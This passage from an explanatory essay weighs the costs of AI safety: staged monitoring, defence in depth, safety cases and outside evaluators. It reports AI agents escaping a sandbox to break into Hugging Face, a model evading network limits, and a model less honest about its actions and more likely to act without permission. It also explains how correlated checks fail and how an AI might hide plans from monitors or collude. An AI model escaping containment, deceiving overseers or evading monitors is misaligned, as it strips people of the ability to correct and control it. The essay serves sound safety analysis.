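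OpenAI limits the cost by checking in stages. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, everything first goes through probes of the network's activity. An AI reviewer reads what they flag, plus a random 5% of what they let through, and an investigating agent takes the most suspicious cases. Suppose the server AI issues 10,000 commands and the probes flag 1,000. The reviewer then reads those and 450 of the others, or 1,450 in all. But a harmful command that the probes miss has only a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced training runs, and from its employees' use of its programming tool Codex, straight to the reviewer.

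Restrictions also cause delays. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In August, it wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figures. In September, another model got past the network restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

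The loss of abilities is the hardest drawback to measure, because nobody sees what a rejected action would have achieved. If an overseer refuses a firewall setting that nobody understands, the company never learns how well it would have worked. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet, so they can't practise on it. It also gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it has not lost all of that work.

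OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed deliberately giving up some AI abilities through shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that even an AI with good goals could escape human control if it could do far more than people can understand. Such a limit would keep the capability gap small enough for oversight to work, but it would require measuring that gap. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps.

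### Could safety cost almost nothing?

Christiano responded to the competitiveness argument by looking for methods that would put developers who used them at almost no disadvantage. He wanted a general way to turn any technique that AI developers use into an aligned version (one that does what people want) with about the same abilities.

Wei Dai thought it unlikely that an AI could be aligned without some disadvantage. An aligned AI needs something extra, such as a person who stays in control or a procedure for working out what people want. An AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, doesn't need this. Engineers have to design, maintain and protect the extra part, and it would give attackers another target.

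Christiano thought that protecting the people in control should be no harder than protecting the AI's hardware. Dai answered that an AI can copy itself, move to other hardware or redesign its software to resist an attack, but people can't. Christiano replied that the same defences would work for people once computers could run accurate simulations of them, and that the simulations would give attackers only a tiny additional target. He didn't yet see why attacks before then should cause significant losses. Dai also expected competitors to keep inventing techniques that didn't fit the existing method of control, so Christiano would have to find an aligned version of each one quickly enough to keep up.

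Dai was almost certain that efficient aligned AIs were possible, but he expected them to take more time and resources to build, for many "messy" reasons rather than because of any law of nature. If he was right, we could infer little about other approaches from a proof that one can't be competitive.

OpenAI's figures support Dai's view that safety adds overhead. They don't refute Christiano, who only needed the overhead to be small and whose own methods OpenAI wasn't testing. Whether 20% is small enough depends on how close the competition is. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, estimates that the United States is several months ahead of China in AI. OpenAI's two pauses came to 25 days. A country with that lead can pause for that long and stay ahead, but a company whose nearest rival is a few weeks behind might lose its lead.

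### Should a method already work on current models?

A developer with a limited budget has to choose which safety methods to fund. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025) that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so researchers can test safety methods now. He doubts that methods which show no sign of working on current models will work on later ones.

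Monitoring and verified software around an AI do well by this standard because companies can already use them, while proofs about a large language model's own outputs do badly. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification, and of no demonstration of debate built into a highly capable general system.

Barak's doubt is a good reason to ask for early experiments, but a method may fail them because the models aren't yet good enough to carry it out. AI-written proofs about seL4, for instance, improved a lot after weak early results, so it would have been wrong to dismiss them at first.

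A method that works now may stop working, as the decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra suggests. Barak wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety, so that the amount grows with capabilities. He thinks monitoring could eventually need more computing power than the work it monitors, which would be at least five times OpenAI's current estimate.

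### Making every competitor pay

Airlines and nuclear power companies accept high safety costs, partly because regulators require the same of their competitors. If every AI developer had to spend 20% on monitoring, none would gain an advantage by skipping it. Prices might rise, but cheaper, unsafe products would no longer be on the market.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced that OpenAI would push for mandatory national safety requirements. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that its pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let careful companies keep developing without falling behind.

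But the comparison with regulated industries has limits. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but Barak notes that it took 50 years to cut the death rate per distance travelled by a factor of about 100, and he thinks AI will have less time than that. Safety is also easier to measure in aviation, where regulators can count crashes, than in general AI, which can fail in as many ways as people can misuse intelligence.

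Not everyone who could set standards wants to make them compulsory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) accepts that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices. But the institute says it is not seeking to mandate requirements and wants to help the industry develop them. A national law would also leave foreign competitors free to avoid the cost of complying.

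Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pay for expensive methods, because they face less commercial pressure. This would help most if a public project could build a system as useful as the commercial ones. Otherwise, companies would keep selling their cheaper systems.

### When three checks are no better than one

Dai concluded from the likely cost of alignment that other researchers should pursue approaches with different preconditions, so that the approaches wouldn't all fail together. Developers can apply the same idea within one system through defence in depth, which means using several protections so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm.

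The benefit depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose the company has three checks on its server AI, and each misses 10% of harmful commands. If they fail independently, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of harmful commands. If they miss exactly the same commands, together they still miss 10%, and the company has paid for two useless checks.

Different checks can still miss the same commands. Suppose one harmful command in ten is part of a clever attack, and each check misses 90% of those and about 1.1% of the rest. Each check still misses 10% of harmful commands overall.

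| How the checks fail | Each check misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 0.1% |
| Mostly on clever attacks | 10% | 7.3% |
| On exactly the same commands | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the three checks miss 73 times as much as a calculation that assumes independence predicts, although no check is a copy of another. An AI clever enough to find a hole in the sandbox may also be clever enough to keep its plan out of its chain of thought and to write code that a reviewer will approve. If it can choose which attack to try, it will look for one that gets past all three checks.

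The three structural restrictions can also share a gap that an AI could exploit without being clever. If nobody has considered that encrypting the customers' data could destroy it, the gate's specification may allow the encryption, the overseer may not look for it, and the workers who check small pieces may never be asked about it.

One layer can sometimes catch another's failure. In the September incident, a mistake in the network settings let the model reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring still worked because it tracked the model's behaviour and didn't depend on the network settings being right. OpenAI has also built a control system that can stop a model's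 output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but not to prevent harm that the model can do with a single command.

OpenAI also ran its new monitoring system on the records of the Hugging Face attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but an attack that engineers have already studied is easier to catch than a new one.

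### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai examined how much safety techniques overlap in their weaknesses. They chose seven techniques and seven failure modes, meaning conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. They judged each of the 49 combinations by argument, drawing on earlier research.

The failure modes are:

- Developers can't or won't pay the cost.
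- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to have good goals.
- AIs collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The table counts the failure modes that Dung and Mai marked for each technique.

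| Technique | How it works | Failure modes | Is cost one of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's ratings supply the reward | 5 | No |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers using written rules | 6 | No |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | No |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a judge | 5, and 1 unclear | Unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers change the network's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 | No |
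| Scientist AI | An AI explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear | Yes |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among AIs, and a new model learns from the result | 2 | Yes |

The three techniques that train on feedback require few resources but share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses apart from the resources they require. Every technique except Scientist AI depends on good behaviour carrying over from training to new situations, which Carlsmith considers very hard to test.

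Dung and Mai call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising, but think private laboratories are unlikely to pay for them. They also see potentially large gains from combining debate with representation engineering, which they say would prevent almost all the failure modes if the two are compatible. Debate is meant to expose a model that hides bad goals, while representation engineering doesn't depend on judges or on AIs refusing to collude. Together they cover five of the seven failure modes. They share a sixth, because both depend on training carrying over to new situations. The seventh is cost, which remains uncertain, and a low-cost technique can't make up for an expensive one because a developer who uses both pays for both.

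These counts are less solid than they look in the table. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory", and their text is sometimes inconsistent with their table. For iterated amplification, they write that AIs working on different parts of a task might deceive people or collude, but the table marks both problems as absent. Counting them would raise its total from two to four. The low total also depends on developers teaching the model its abilities without pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text), which all leading language models rely on.

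A larger problem is that we can't tell from these judgements how often two techniques fail in the same cases. Two monitors might both be vulnerable to deception but miss different lies. To measure the overlap, researchers could plant 1,000 faults and run both checks on all of them. If each check misses 100 and they fail independently, about ten faults should get past both. If 80 get past both, the second check catches only 20 of the 100 faults that the first one missed.

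The study also leaves out monitoring and other controls that developers could apply to a finished model. It includes no formal proofs either, so its results don't show whether a verified gate would fail along with debate or human feedback.

### Putting the layers into a safety case

A developer who uses several layers still has to show that together they are good enough. Companies in industries where failures can kill people often do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For an AI, the simplest argument is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of more dangerous systems would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the AI won't use its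 abilities to cause catastrophic harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Its guidelines combine a restriction on content with two on structure, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

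- **Alignment training:** Developers clean up training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit their tests, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test.
- **Containment:** Developers run models in sandboxes and use versions of the model itself to search for ways out. They store records of what the agents did where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for harmful actions, alerts a person and can automatically pause the run.

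Safety layers can weaken one another as well as fail together. For example, alignment training can make a model's chain of thought less informative for monitors. One rule prevents this by withholding the chain of thought from the programs that score the model's work.

The proposal also restricts the company. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

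The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. Once people use a model for practical work, it needs more access, so alignment and controls on the wider system become more important. The server AI, for example, can't restart machines from inside a sealed sandbox. OpenAI therefore relies more on a model's goals when the model can do more damage.

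Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, objects that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Because the pressure to continue will be great, he expects unclear arguments to win approval, so that companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". He also thinks blocking only dangerous releases would be too late, since someone could steal a model before its release. As a stopgap, he would restrict the use of new models for AI research, for example by requiring a six-month delay. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training, which partly addresses his concern about timing, but they don't specify how much evidence reviewers should require.

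Outside assessors could make it harder for a company to approve its own weak argument. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may remove confidential information. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as employees.

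Apollo will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models work against their developers:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

The third of these four supports for a safety case depends heavily on the fourth, because if models can hide their reasoning, finding no attempts in the records is weak evidence that there were none. The second is also weak if the models can recognise a test. Apollo would therefore learn more from planting subversive behaviour in some models and counting how often OpenAI's monitors detect it than from searching more records in which the monitors have found nothing.
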